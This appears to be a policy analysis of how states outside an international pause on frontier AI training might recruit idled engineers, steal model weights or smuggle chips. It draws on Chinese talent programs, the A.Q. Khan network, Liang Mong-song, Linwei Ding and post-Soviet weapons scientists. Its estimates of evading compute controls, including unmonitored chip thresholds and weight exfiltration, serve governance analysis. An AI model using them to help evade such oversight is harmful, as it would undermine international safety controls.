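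The Young Thousand Talents branch required full-time work in China. It began in 2010 and targeted scientists under 40, according to Physics World's *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost* (2023). Times Higher Education's *China's Young Thousand Talents fails to attract 'top' scientists* reports that recruits got a tax-free payment of 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, and between 1 and 3 million yuan to start a laboratory. Even the largest grant would not buy the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft lets anyone keep unmonitored. The program suited professors who needed a small laboratory, but a frontier engineer would need an employer that already had a cluster.

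China stopped publicizing its recruits after the American prosecutions began. Reuters reported in 2023 that a program called Qiming had taken over much of the recruiting, with typical signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan and help with buying a home. Headhunters find many of the candidates. *In the race to attract the world's smartest minds, China is gaining* (McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong, 2025) cites one in eastern China, who specializes in a government-backed funding program, as saying that changes in US policy could bring in more applications. A headhunter can gauge people's interest before any official has to contact them.

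Since October 2025 China has also offered the K visa to young science and technology graduates, who can apply without an employer or an invitation. It would suit an H-1B holder who had lost their job and had 60 days to leave the United States, because they could move first and look for work later.

Chinese companies now do much of the recruiting themselves. KrASIA reports that Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou had booths for returnees at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and that the OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu moved to Tencent. Damien Ma, director of the research center Carnegie China, says in InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) that pay in China is now fairly close to Silicon Valley's.

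### Who accepted, and how they did

The most careful study of any of these programs is Shi, Liu and Wang's *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful in recruiting and nurturing top-caliber scientists?* (2023). It covers the program's first four cohorts, starting in 2011, and compares 339 scientists who accepted an offer with 73 who declined and stayed abroad.

The 82 percent acceptance rate is a poor guide to how many idled engineers would accept an offer, because candidates generally applied through a Chinese institution that already wanted them. Most had therefore considered the move seriously before any offer arrived.

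Those who accepted were strong researchers, but their earlier publications placed them, as a group, below the top category. After moving, they published more in journals of every quality tier. Shi, Liu and Wang attribute the recruits' advantage over similar scientists who stayed abroad mainly to more funding and larger teams. The stock analysts who kept up their performance after joining stronger banks fit the same pattern, so recruits to a foreign program with a good computing cluster might be nearly as productive as they were in their previous jobs.

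The program recruited very few people who were not Chinese, according to Physics World. A state with a small diaspora in frontier AI would probably get worse results for the same money.

### Researchers moving between China and the United States

In October 2026 the New York Times reported that China was still struggling to attract foreign AI researchers, despite its new visa and generous grants. Its figures come from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), which sampled 10,280 authors of papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, about 40 percent of the total. The study records where each author took a first degree and where each now works, and compares the results with an earlier sample:

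| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sample working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Share of sample working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Share of those with a Chinese first degree who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Researchers with a Chinese first degree in the US, for each one with a US first degree in China | 46 | 30 |

Press reports have misstated the last row. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* says that for every 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States, one researcher made the reverse move that year. The ratio compares two groups of residents, regardless of when they arrived, and leaves out Chinese researchers who returned home.

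Very few foreigners work in China. About 4,100 people in the sample work there, and 97 percent of them took their first degree there, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*, leaving roughly 120 who took theirs elsewhere. China's gains have come from graduates who stayed. Investor Kevin Xu says in Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc khó thu hút nhân tài AI nước ngoài* that a job at DeepSeek now carries about as much prestige as one at OpenAI. Beijing has also stopped some AI founders and researchers from traveling.

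*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had joined Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. On average, under 2 percent a year left for China. With only 100 people, the true six-year share could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18 percent. The study's method note (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) defines an institution's country by its headquarters, so a Microsoft researcher in Beijing would count as working at an American institution.

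Of the few who returned, two founded companies, two took senior roles at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot AI, which has raised more than a billion dollars and makes the widely used Kimi models. He is about the best example for MIRI's argument, but he went home to a country with plenty of engineers, investors and accelerators. He would have achieved much less in a country without them.

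Younger researchers probably leave more readily. MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China's AI talent pool* (2024) reports that one in five AI researchers who attended graduate school in the United States did not stay to work there. These figures may not yet reflect the effects of recent American visa restrictions and research funding cuts, since most people in the samples chose where to study years ago. McCarthy and colleagues counted at least 85 scientists in all fields who left the United States for full-time jobs at Chinese institutions between the start of 2024 and September 2025, more than half of them in 2025.

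### When the limits are at home

None of these researchers left because their work had become illegal. The closest case with good data is stem-cell research in the United States. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research to lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private or state money to create and study new lines, but the federal government pays for most US academic biology.

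Many people expected large numbers of stem-cell scientists to leave the United States. Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem-cell scientist, left San Francisco for Britain that summer. He had decided to go before Bush announced the policy, and he cited political uncertainty about his research. Some AI engineers might likewise leave while states were still negotiating a pause, before anything forbade it.

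Levine surveyed American stem-cell scientists in 2005 and researchers in less controversial fields a few months later (*Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, 2006). Among heads of laboratories, 34 percent of the stem-cell scientists thought they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21 percent of those in the other fields. Laboratory heads working on stem cells were also 5.3 times as likely to have had at least one job offer from abroad in the previous year, according to excerpts from Levine's Nature Biotechnology article in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006).

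Verginer and Riccaboni (2021), in *Stem cell legislation and its impact on the geographic preferences*, reconstructed scientists' actual moves from the addresses on their published papers. Among scientists who changed cities, those working on human embryonic stem cells became more likely to go abroad in 2003, but the rise was within the margin of error and soon reversed. Verginer and Riccaboni found no conclusive evidence that the funding limits had pushed people out of the country.

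In 2004, California voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research. Among human embryonic stem-cell researchers who moved, the probability of choosing California rose from 5 percent in 2003 to 12 percent in 2006, then fell back to the 7 percent typical of life scientists.

The stem-cell case probably understates how many engineers would consider emigrating to continue frontier training during an international pause. Bush's policy was much milder than a ban, and biologists could continue their work by moving to California, while engineers would have no such option within the country. On the other hand, a biologist could work in almost any well-equipped university abroad, while a frontier engineer would need one of a handful of very large clusters.

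Levine also asked what would draw scientists to a new place. About 37 percent of laboratory heads said a strong network of collaborators mattered most, while 15 percent said state research funding did. A state would therefore struggle most to attract its first few recruits, and would have good reason to hire a whole team at once.

### If China is inside

Plan A and the MIRI draft both depend on the United States and China joining. MIRI's post calls them necessary members, along with states such as Taiwan and the Netherlands that control parts of the chip supply chain. If China joined, its recruitment effort, the largest that exists now, would no longer openly offer frontier training. China could still hire people for permitted work, and could hide a covert program among that hiring.

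Several wealthy allies of the United States would probably also join the agreement. The European Union put €500 million into attracting researchers for 2025 to 2027, and Canada announced a C$1.7 billion program in late 2025. During a pause, offers like these could help keep researchers inside the agreement. The United States would lose some of the know-how for restarting its own training, but no program outside the agreement would gain it.

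States outside the agreement would differ greatly in what they could do with a recruit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 percent. Its data cover only some of the world's clusters and predate much of the data center construction in the Persian Gulf states.

The Gulf states are the most worrying candidates. The United Arab Emirates has no personal income tax and gives selected specialists ten-year residence without a sponsoring employer. It also has a university devoted to AI and a state research center in Abu Dhabi, the Technology Innovation Institute, that has already trained Falcon 180B. This model, released in 2023, has 180 billion weights and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, its training took about 3.8 × 10^24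 FLOP, more than Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-V3 and well above the MIRI draft's ceiling.

In November 2025 the United States approved the export of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to each of two companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. If each chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and runs at half its peak speed, 35,000 of them could reach 10^24 FLOP in under seven hours and 10^26 FLOP in about four weeks. Power would not be a constraint, since the chips would need about 70 megawatts, at roughly 2 kilowatts each including cooling, and the Emirates is planning a 5,000-megawatt data center campus.

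India is a less obvious destination than the Gulf states, but unlike them it could draw on a diaspora of AI researchers. Hindustan Times reports that of the 411 researchers in the Carnegie sample whose first degree is from India, only 10 percent work there, so about 370 work elsewhere. If India stayed outside a pause, as it stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it could offer many of them legal work at home. By late 2025 the Indian government had arranged subsidized access to about 38,000 GPUs, but they are spread among several cloud companies, and a frontier training run needs thousands in one place.

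Russia has far fewer AI chips. Three supercomputers that the technology company Yandex had built by 2021 contained about 3,800 A100s in total. Running together at half speed, they would need about 20 days for a training run of 10^24 FLOP and more than five years for one a hundred times larger. Iran and North Korea have even fewer chips, and Iran has had repeated power shortages. A small state with neither chips nor spare power might still host a company that wanted to escape inspection, but the company's engineers would have to rent accelerators elsewhere.

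MIRI proposes dealing with all of these states by controlling chips. The coalition would stop selling them accelerators and chipmaking equipment, and their existing chips would gradually fail or go out of date. The countries with the most chips tend to depend heavily on trade with the United States or China, so they would be the easiest to pressure into joining. The argument is strong in the case of Russia and Iran but weaker for the Gulf, where installed chips would keep working for years unless somebody disabled them.

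Better algorithms could also let a state do more with a fixed stock of chips. If the computation needed to reach a given capability kept falling threefold a year, a state with a hundredth of the computing power used to train today's best models could match them in a little over four years. Progress would almost certainly be slower with most of the world's researchers idle, and MIRI thinks algorithmic gains would take many years to cancel the coalition's advantage. Recruits would speed up progress most if they brought unpublished methods.

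### How few would be enough

MIRI proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, partly to make them more expensive for hostile states to hire. A foreign state could spend less than the coalition, which would have to make an acceptable offer to every engineer because nobody can tell in advance who might leave. Paying 10,000 people $500,000 each would cost $5 billion a year, while a state that wanted 40 of them could pay $10 million each and spend $400 million. The payments might still be worthwhile, because most engineers would rather not emigrate and only need a decent reason to stay, but at that price the coalition could not outbid a rich government for someone willing to go.

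The number of recruits a country needed would depend mostly on which specialists it already had. In the earlier model, with 2,000 idled people and ten specialties, a country that attracted ten recruits on average had about a 1 percent chance of covering every specialty, and most of that chance came from cases where it got several more than ten. If the country already had capable people in seven of the specialties, as a state that had trained its own large model might, an average of ten recruits would give it about a 25 percent chance of covering the other three, and an average of 20 would give it about a 65 percent chance.

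These figures assume that people arrive at random, but a competent recruiter would seek out the specialists it needed. A state that had the chips and knew which three specialists it lacked might need to persuade only three people. The Emirates has had trouble keeping such people, however. The founders of Adaptive ML, a startup with offices in Paris and New York, had earlier worked together on the Emirates' Falcon models.

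## What one engineer can carry: the A.Q. Khan network and later cases

The career of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, is the usual evidence that a state may need only one recruit. In the 1970s he copied plans for uranium centrifuges in the Netherlands, and Pakistan built its enrichment program on them. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the technology from Pakistan to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The four states started from similar designs but got very different results.

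### Khan in the Netherlands

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the variety that splits easily, and a bomb needs about 90 percent. A gas centrifuge raises the share by spinning uranium in gas form, so that the heavier atoms drift toward the wall. *Who Invented the Centrifuge?* (Broad, 2004) puts the speed at about 100 times that of a good washing machine. Each centrifuge raises the share only a little, so a plant connects hundreds or thousands of them in a cascade.

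Khan finished a doctorate in Belgium in 1972 and joined FDO, an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam. FDO worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco, an enrichment company that British, Dutch and West German firms had founded in 1971. Khan specialized in metals, but he also read German, so FDO had him translate. In the autumn of 1974 he spent 16 days at Urenco's plant in Almelo, translating reports on the most advanced German centrifuge.

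India had tested a nuclear device that May, and Khan had written to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his help. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, he took centrifuge designs and a list of 100 companies that supplied parts and materials, and the list may have been more valuable than the designs. A Dutch court convicted him of industrial espionage in 1983, but the verdict was later overturned on a technicality, according to Brown Political Review's *AQ Khan's Deals for the Bomb*.

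Khan had not designed any of these machines. He was useful to Pakistan because he had seen most of the project, knew who made what, and turned out to be a forceful manager. A government that watched only the most famous researchers during a training pause could easily overlook someone like him.

### What Pakistan still had to do

Besides the plans, Pakistan needed rotor tubes made of a special steel, bearings, vacuum equipment, electronics to drive the motors at a steady speed, and a plant to turn uranium into gas. Khan's laboratory at Kahuta bought much of this abroad in the late 1970s. A Dutch company supplied thousands of unfinished rotor tubes, a British one the electronics, and a West German one the gas plant. Khan knew which firms to ask, and export controls often covered complete centrifuges but not their parts.

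Pakistan also had plenty of people who could work with the technology. It had been sending scientists abroad for training since the 1950s, and army engineers built the plant. The government gave Khan money with very little oversight. Even so, many early centrifuges broke. By Khan's account, the laboratory first enriched uranium in 1978. It probably reached weapons grade in the early 1980s, six or seven years after the laboratory opened.

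A 1960 forecast gives a rough idea of how much time the theft saved. Union Carbide, which ran the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory for the US government, estimated how long different countries would need to make uranium for weapons with centrifuges. According to *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr 2015), it expected this to take about five years for an industrial country such as Sweden, 6.5 for an intermediate one such as Brazil, and eight for a non-industrial one such as Egypt, which would also need help from an industrial country. Pakistan in the 1970s was somewhere between Brazil and Egypt. If the forecast was roughly right, the stolen plans and supplier list saved it perhaps a year or two. But nobody had run even two connected centrifuges at the time of the forecast, so the true saving could have been much larger.

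### Three customers

In the late 1980s Khan and his suppliers began to sell through the network they had used for buying. Iran bought drawings and parts in 1987 and more in the 1990s. According to the Washington Institute, Khan claimed that Pakistan gave North Korea machinery, drawings and technical advice for at least six years, though North Korea has denied buying enrichment technology. Libya placed the largest order, in the late 1990s, for a plant of 10,000 centrifuges.

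It is still unclear how far Khan acted for his government. A research dossier discussed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists concludes that he was both an official and a businessman, and more one or the other depending on the circumstances. His suppliers were mostly private companies and middlemen in Europe, Dubai, Turkey, South Africa and Malaysia, some of whom probably did not know what they were making.

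In October 2003 German and Italian authorities stopped a ship, the BBC China, that was carrying centrifuge parts made in Malaysia to Libya. Libya, already in secret talks with Britain and the United States, gave up its weapons programs that December. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. The president pardoned him the next day and put him under house arrest.

### Why Libya could not enrich uranium

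By the time Libya gave up its nuclear weapons program, it had 20 assembled centrifuges of the older type and parts for about 200 more. It also had many parts for the newer type and a design for a bomb. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors found one completed cascade of nine machines and two unfinished ones. Libya told the inspectors it had never put uranium into any of them.

Some of the reasons were simple. Most of the parts Libya had received for the newer machines were casings. The rotors, by far the hardest part to make, had not arrived. Libya had bought machine tools to make its own, but it had little precision industry and few engineers who could use the tools. It also moved the equipment between sites to hide it.

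Libya's earlier failure is better evidence of what one expert can do. In the 1980s it hired a foreign centrifuge expert, who worked there for about ten years. The IAEA reported that when he left in 1992, the country still had no working centrifuge. His experience, a decade of work and the backing of a rich government were evidently not enough when nobody around him could do the rest of the work.

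Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, says in MIT News' *3 Questions* that the remaining hard part is knowing how to run a research and development program. He gives Libya as a case where politics, bureaucracy and culture held the work back. Libya's record is incomplete, though, because Khan's suppliers meant to deliver almost everything and might have sent the rotors if the ship had arrived and the orders had continued.

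### Zippe's centrifuge from memory

Gernot Zippe made a similar transfer without any documents. The Soviet Union captured Zippe, an Austrian physicist, in 1945 and put him to work on centrifuges in a group of about 60 experts led by the German physicist Max Steenbeck. Zippe was the lead experimenter. After years of trial and error, the team built a light rotor that stood on a needle, with a magnet steadying the top, so there was very little friction.

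The Soviets released Zippe in 1956 and let him take no notes. At a meeting in Amsterdam the next year, he found that Western work was far behind. "I had it in my head," he recalled in Broad's article *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*, reposted by Electricity Forum. From 1958 he worked at the University of Virginia on a US government contract, and within about two years he had rebuilt the Soviet centrifuge.

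Zippe had several advantages that Libya's expert lacked. The physicist Jesse Beams had been developing centrifuges at Virginia since the 1930s, so he joined people who already understood the problem and had a good workshop. The machine was small, and Zippe could build one, watch it fail and try again. He had also done the original experiments himself, over roughly a decade, whereas Khan had mostly read about other people's.

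The American government then lost control of the result. The work was unclassified, and its progress reports, including diagrams and photographs, stayed public, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Nuclear Secrecy Blog, 2012). Washington asked Zippe, who had brought the know-how out of the Soviet Union in his memory, to become a US citizen and join its secret program. He refused and went to work in West Germany, whose centrifuges developed from his. In 1960 the United States persuaded Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to classify further work, and by late 1966 only 495 Americans held clearances for centrifuge information, according to Burr. Khan, who took the know-how out of the Netherlands on paper, translated German reports from that classified program in 1974.

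### Montgomery and Kemp

Political scientists and engineers have drawn opposite lessons from the Khan network. Montgomery (2005), in *Ringing in Proliferation*, argues that the network's customers lacked tacit knowledge, which shipments of parts could not supply. He found that Iran, North Korea and Libya had been unable to cut their development times significantly. He concludes that governments should focus on hub states such as Pakistan, which have the experience and can pass it on, and should offer them rewards as well as threats.

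Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly every state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. The design dates from the 1960s, and ordinary machine tools and published information are now enough to build it. He draws on the history of 20 countries' programs, interviews with technical directors, and declassified American and British studies. Thirteen of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help, according to a review by Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, titled *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. Kemp accepts that controls can slow a program and limit it to poorer machines, but he doesn't think they can stop one.

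Montgomery's and Kemp's accounts both imply that Khan's sales mattered less than most people think, because weak customers couldn't use what they bought and strong ones could have managed alone. They disagree about how long weak customers would stay weak. Montgomery expects their lack of experience to remain an obstacle for a long time, while Kemp expects a reasonably organized team to gain that experience by building machines and breaking them.

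Events since 2005 support Kemp's view in the long run and Montgomery's on speed. Iran announced in April 2006 that it had enriched uranium in a cascade of 164 centrifuges, 19 years after its first purchase, and it had about 19,000 machines by the time Jenkins wrote. In 2010 North Korea showed an American visitor a hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges. Both countries succeeded, but slowly, and historians still dispute whether Khan's help gave Iran a real head start. Iran also stopped and restarted its program for political reasons, so it didn't spend all 19 years learning.

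Kemp's sample may also overstate the recipients' abilities. A country that tried for two years and quietly gave up is much less likely to appear in a history of enrichment programs than one that built a plant. Several of the states that succeeded alone, such as Sweden and Italy, had excellent engineering industries.

### Liang Mong-song

In a more recent case, an engineer joined a company that was already good at making chips. Liang Mong-song spent about 17 years at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and became one of its senior research directors. He left in 2009, taught at a South Korean university with ties to Samsung, and formally joined Samsung in 2011.

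Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process by a length in nanometers, and smaller numbers mean denser chips. Samsung had been behind TSMC, but in early 2015 it began mass production at 14 nanometers, some months before TSMC's equivalent process, and won part of Apple's orders for that year's iPhone chip. TSMC sued Liang, and an expert report found that Samsung's processes had grown much more like TSMC's, though TSMC commissioned the report, so it is hardly neutral. Taiwanese courts barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. Samsung had thousands of engineers and had shared research with IBM for years, so it might have caught up without him, though probably later.

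In October 2017 Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, which was then struggling at 28 nanometers. Two years later it was producing 14-nanometer chips. In a December 2020 resignation letter, which he later withdrew, Liang wrote that his team had gone from 28 to 7 nanometers in about three years and that most companies would need more than ten. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but a Huawei phone released in August 2023 did contain a 7-nanometer chip from SMIC.

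The same letter credits more than 2,000 engineers. SMIC had been hiring from TSMC almost since its founding in 2000, and TSMC alleged in a lawsuit that SMIC had taken more than 100 of its employees, yet SMIC stayed years behind TSMC. Liang probably added experience of the whole sequence, including knowledge of which routes to the next generation would fail. He could not bring the machines that print the finest features, which the Netherlands has not let its company ASML sell to SMIC. SMIC has therefore had to reach each new generation with older tools, at high cost.

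### Linwei Ding

The case closest to frontier training is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who worked on the systems that run its AI supercomputers. For about a year from May 2022, he copied confidential files to a personal account, more than 500 according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the files described Google's own accelerators, its GPU systems, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one.

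While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and in 2023 founded another, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. A Zhisuan document mentioned Google's platform of ten thousand chips and contained the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it." Ding had an intern scan his badge at Google's office while he was in China.

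In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), the US Department of Justice called it the country's first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that, when Ding copied the files, he knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. The theft counts stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that he also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution.

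MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the US State Department sanctioned Ding's business network in October and that Ding is appealing his conviction. Five Chinese entities are on the sanctions list (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

The case is good evidence that documents can easily leave a large company, since the copying went on for about a year and Google grew suspicious only in December 2023. It shows little about what the documents were worth. Ding's lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could see the files and that there was no evidence anyone had used them commercially, and the FBI searched his home only weeks after he resigned. Zhisuan would also have had trouble using the files on Google's accelerators, since it would have needed a factory like TSMC's to make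 the chips. Files on running ordinary Nvidia GPUs would have been much easier to use.

### Which conditions apply to AI training

The cases differ in what the person carried and in what was waiting for them:

| Person and destination | What they brought | What the recipient had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zippe, University of Virginia | Memory and practical skill | Centrifuge specialists and a workshop | Working machine in about two years |
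| Khan, Pakistan | Designs and a supplier list | Trained scientists, money, imported parts | Weapons-grade uranium in six or seven years |
| Khan's suppliers, Libya | Designs and some parts | Few engineers, little precision industry | No enrichment by 2003 |
| Liang, SMIC | Memory and practical skill | About 2,000 engineers and working factories | 14-nanometer chips in about two years |
| Ding, Zhisuan | Documents | A new company looking for investors | No known product |

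The successful transfers all had a capable team at the receiving end, suitable equipment, and at least two years. Documents helped Khan, who had relatively little experience of his own, but Zippe worked without them and Liang claimed to have done the same. These are only five cases, all famous, and they presumably leave out many engineers who changed sides without making any difference.

An AI engineer's files are much easier to carry than Khan's documents were, and more useful. The code that trains a frontier model would fit on a phone, and a finished model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive.

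Khan could steal the plans for enriching uranium but not the enriched uranium itself. Someone who took a model's weights would have the finished model without needing to train it. This happened on a small scale in January 2024, when an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked the weights of one of Mistral's models, and other people were soon running it on their own computers.

Running a stolen model takes far less equipment than training one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 16 that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored could barely hold the trillion-weight model. They could serve only a modest number of users at once, but that might be enough for a state that mainly wanted help with weapons research or hacking.

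Training a better model would also take accelerators, which an engineer can't copy. The 2,048 that DeepSeek used for V3 would fill 256 servers of about 130 kilograms each, or some 33 tonnes before racks and cooling. A recipient without a cluster would need something like Khan's purchasing network, and such networks exist. In December 2025 US prosecutors described a smuggling ring that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s. At about $31,000 each, that would be roughly 5,000 chips, more than twice the number used for V3. A list of suppliers like Khan's would be of little use, though, because the chipmakers are well known. The useful contacts would be resellers willing to lie about the destination.

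A single recruit might be decisive for a state that lacked only one of the ten specialties in the earlier model, as Liang may have been for SMIC, but a state that lacked most of them would be in Libya's position. An experienced engineer might help most by saying which large experiments not to run. On a cluster the size of DeepSeek's, where a run takes two months, preventing three failed runs would save half a year. Stolen code would not provide that knowledge unless the thief also took the logs of the failed runs.

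The time available to recipients depends on the agreement. A one-year stop like the first one in Plan A is shorter than any of the successful transfers, although a training team would probably learn faster than a centrifuge team because it can test small ideas in hours. Under the MIRI draft, recipients could have decades, which makes Kemp's argument worrying. His argument depends on the basic centrifuge being a fixed target that better tools brought within reach. Frontier AI normally keeps advancing, so a laboratory that copies last year's methods is still a year behind. A pause would fix the target, and states outside the agreement could take as long as they liked to catch up with the last models trained before it. Cheaper chips and any better algorithms they found would make this easier every year.

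A recipient could also become a supplier, as Pakistan did. Montgomery's advice to pressure the hub assumes that its customers keep needing help, which was true of centrifuges because rotors break and cascades need tuning. A buyer of model weights would need much less help after the first copy, though it would still depend on the hub for a better model unless it had a large cluster of its own.

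## Soviet weapons scientists after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union at the end of 1991 is the closest case to a whole expert workforce being idled at once. Its successor states could no longer pay for most of the research they had inherited, whereas Khan, Liang and Ding each left a program that was still running. The match with a training pause is only partial, because nobody banned the work and Russia kept its nuclear weapons and many of their designers. But tens of thousands of specialists in dangerous technologies lost most of their income within a year or two, and Western governments feared that some would sell their knowledge to Iran, Iraq or North Korea.

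### Numbers and pay

*Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reviewed the main Western aid program. Officials told the auditors that several hundred Soviet institutes had employed 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists and thousands of junior scientists and technicians.

Many of the nuclear specialists lived in ten closed cities, fenced towns that outsiders needed permission to enter. Most of the roughly 700,000 residents were family members and service workers. Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization, secretly developed biological weapons. Its former deputy chief, Ken Alibek, who moved to the United States in 1992, said it had more than 30,000 employees. It was part of a larger biological program that used about fifty research and production centers, according to the Congressional Research Service's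 *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons*.

Scientists interviewed for Ganguli's *Saving Soviet Science* (2011) recalled salaries as low as $7 a month, when the average Russian wage was about $26. By the mid-1990s the usual estimate of a mid-level researcher's salary was $100 a month, according to the National Academies, but institutes often paid late. In 1996 Vladimir Nechai, director of the nuclear weapons laboratory at Chelyabinsk-70, killed himself after his staff had gone more than five months without pay, PONARS Eurasia reports.

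### Where they went

Most of the senior people stayed. Directors of some institutes told GAO that about half their staff had left within two years of the collapse, but those who left were mostly junior scientists, technicians and support staff. Ganguli cites Russian government figures for science as a whole. Between 1991 and 1993 the number of researchers fell by 6.5 percent in the Academy of Sciences, which did most of the basic research, and by about a third in industry and universities.

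Scientists who left their laboratories usually left science too. *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000) reports that tens of thousands quit to work as traders and handymen in Russian cities. Many leading scientists took senior positions in the United States and Europe, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2002). Israel and Germany also took in large numbers, partly because both admitted people on the basis of ancestry. About 300 former Biopreparat scientists emigrated, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology), but nobody knew how many had gone to countries suspected of developing biological weapons.

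Few people are known to have worked for hostile states or tried to. Late in 1992 Russian authorities stopped several dozen missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. Most came from one design bureau in the Urals, so they would have moved as a group. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the biological laboratory at Obolensk, wrote in his memoir that he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy. He reportedly got no response.

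The best-known Soviet scientist suspected of helping a foreign nuclear program is Vyacheslav Danilenko, who spent three decades at the Chelyabinsk-70 laboratory. He specialized in using explosives to make tiny diamonds, and similar skills help in designing the explosives that compress a nuclear bomb's core. He denies helping Iran's nuclear program and says his laboratory work had nothing to do with weapons, according to The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011).

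The known cases surely understate the leakage, because scientists could pass on know-how without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) thought the greater risk had shifted to foreigners who trained at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998, the Russian government closed a program for Iranian students at a technical university in St. Petersburg on national security grounds. Idled AI engineers could similarly teach abroad or advise by video call, and a count of emigrants would miss them.

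### The International Science and Technology Center

The main Western response was to pay scientists where they already lived. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which opened in Moscow in 1994. A smaller sister center in Kyiv began funding projects a year later.

A team of scientists would propose a civilian project, such as a cancer drug or a way to clean up pollution. Their own government had to approve it and certify the team's weapons experience. The State, Defense and Energy departments in Washington then checked the project's scientific merit and looked for military uses. They rejected a proposed rocket for launching several satellites at once because the same technology could launch several warheads. They also generally wanted former senior weapons scientists to make up at least half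 of each team.

The center paid the scientists directly into their personal bank accounts. Senior people got $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian worker earned about $4. Center staff visited each project at least once, compared timesheets with financial reports and interviewed participants in private.

ISTC's *Annual Report 2012* gives totals since 1994 of 2,764 projects worth $868 million and $541 million in grants to 75,180 scientists, 60,979 of them in Russia. The grants averaged about $7,200 per scientist over 18 years.

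Most senior scientists on US-funded projects worked on them only part-time. Of the 6,544 who took part through the two centers in 2000, nearly half worked 50 days or fewer, and only 207 worked 200 days or more. The average was probably around 70 days, or a third of a working year, so the United States was paying for the equivalent of about 2,000 full-time researchers.

### Did the money keep scientists from leaving?

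Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes in 2002 and 2003. Half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied without success and 38 percent had never applied.

About a fifth of the Russian scientists surveyed said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. According to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, which summarizes a lecture by Ball, the share was 12 percent among scientists with Western grants and 25 percent among the others. Scientists with Western grants were less willing to go than those with only Russian grants. Older scientists, women and people living around Moscow were also less willing, but weapons experience made no difference.

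Ball concluded that the programs work. The gap is too large to be chance, but the money may not have caused it. Scientists who win Western grants tend to have Western contacts and good reputations, and would probably find Iran less attractive even without the grant. The weaker results for Russian grants fit that explanation, but they also fit the idea that contact with Western colleagues changes minds. The survey left out the nuclear ministry's institutes because the ministry refused access. The State Department program that ran the ISTC grants also paid for this evaluation of them.

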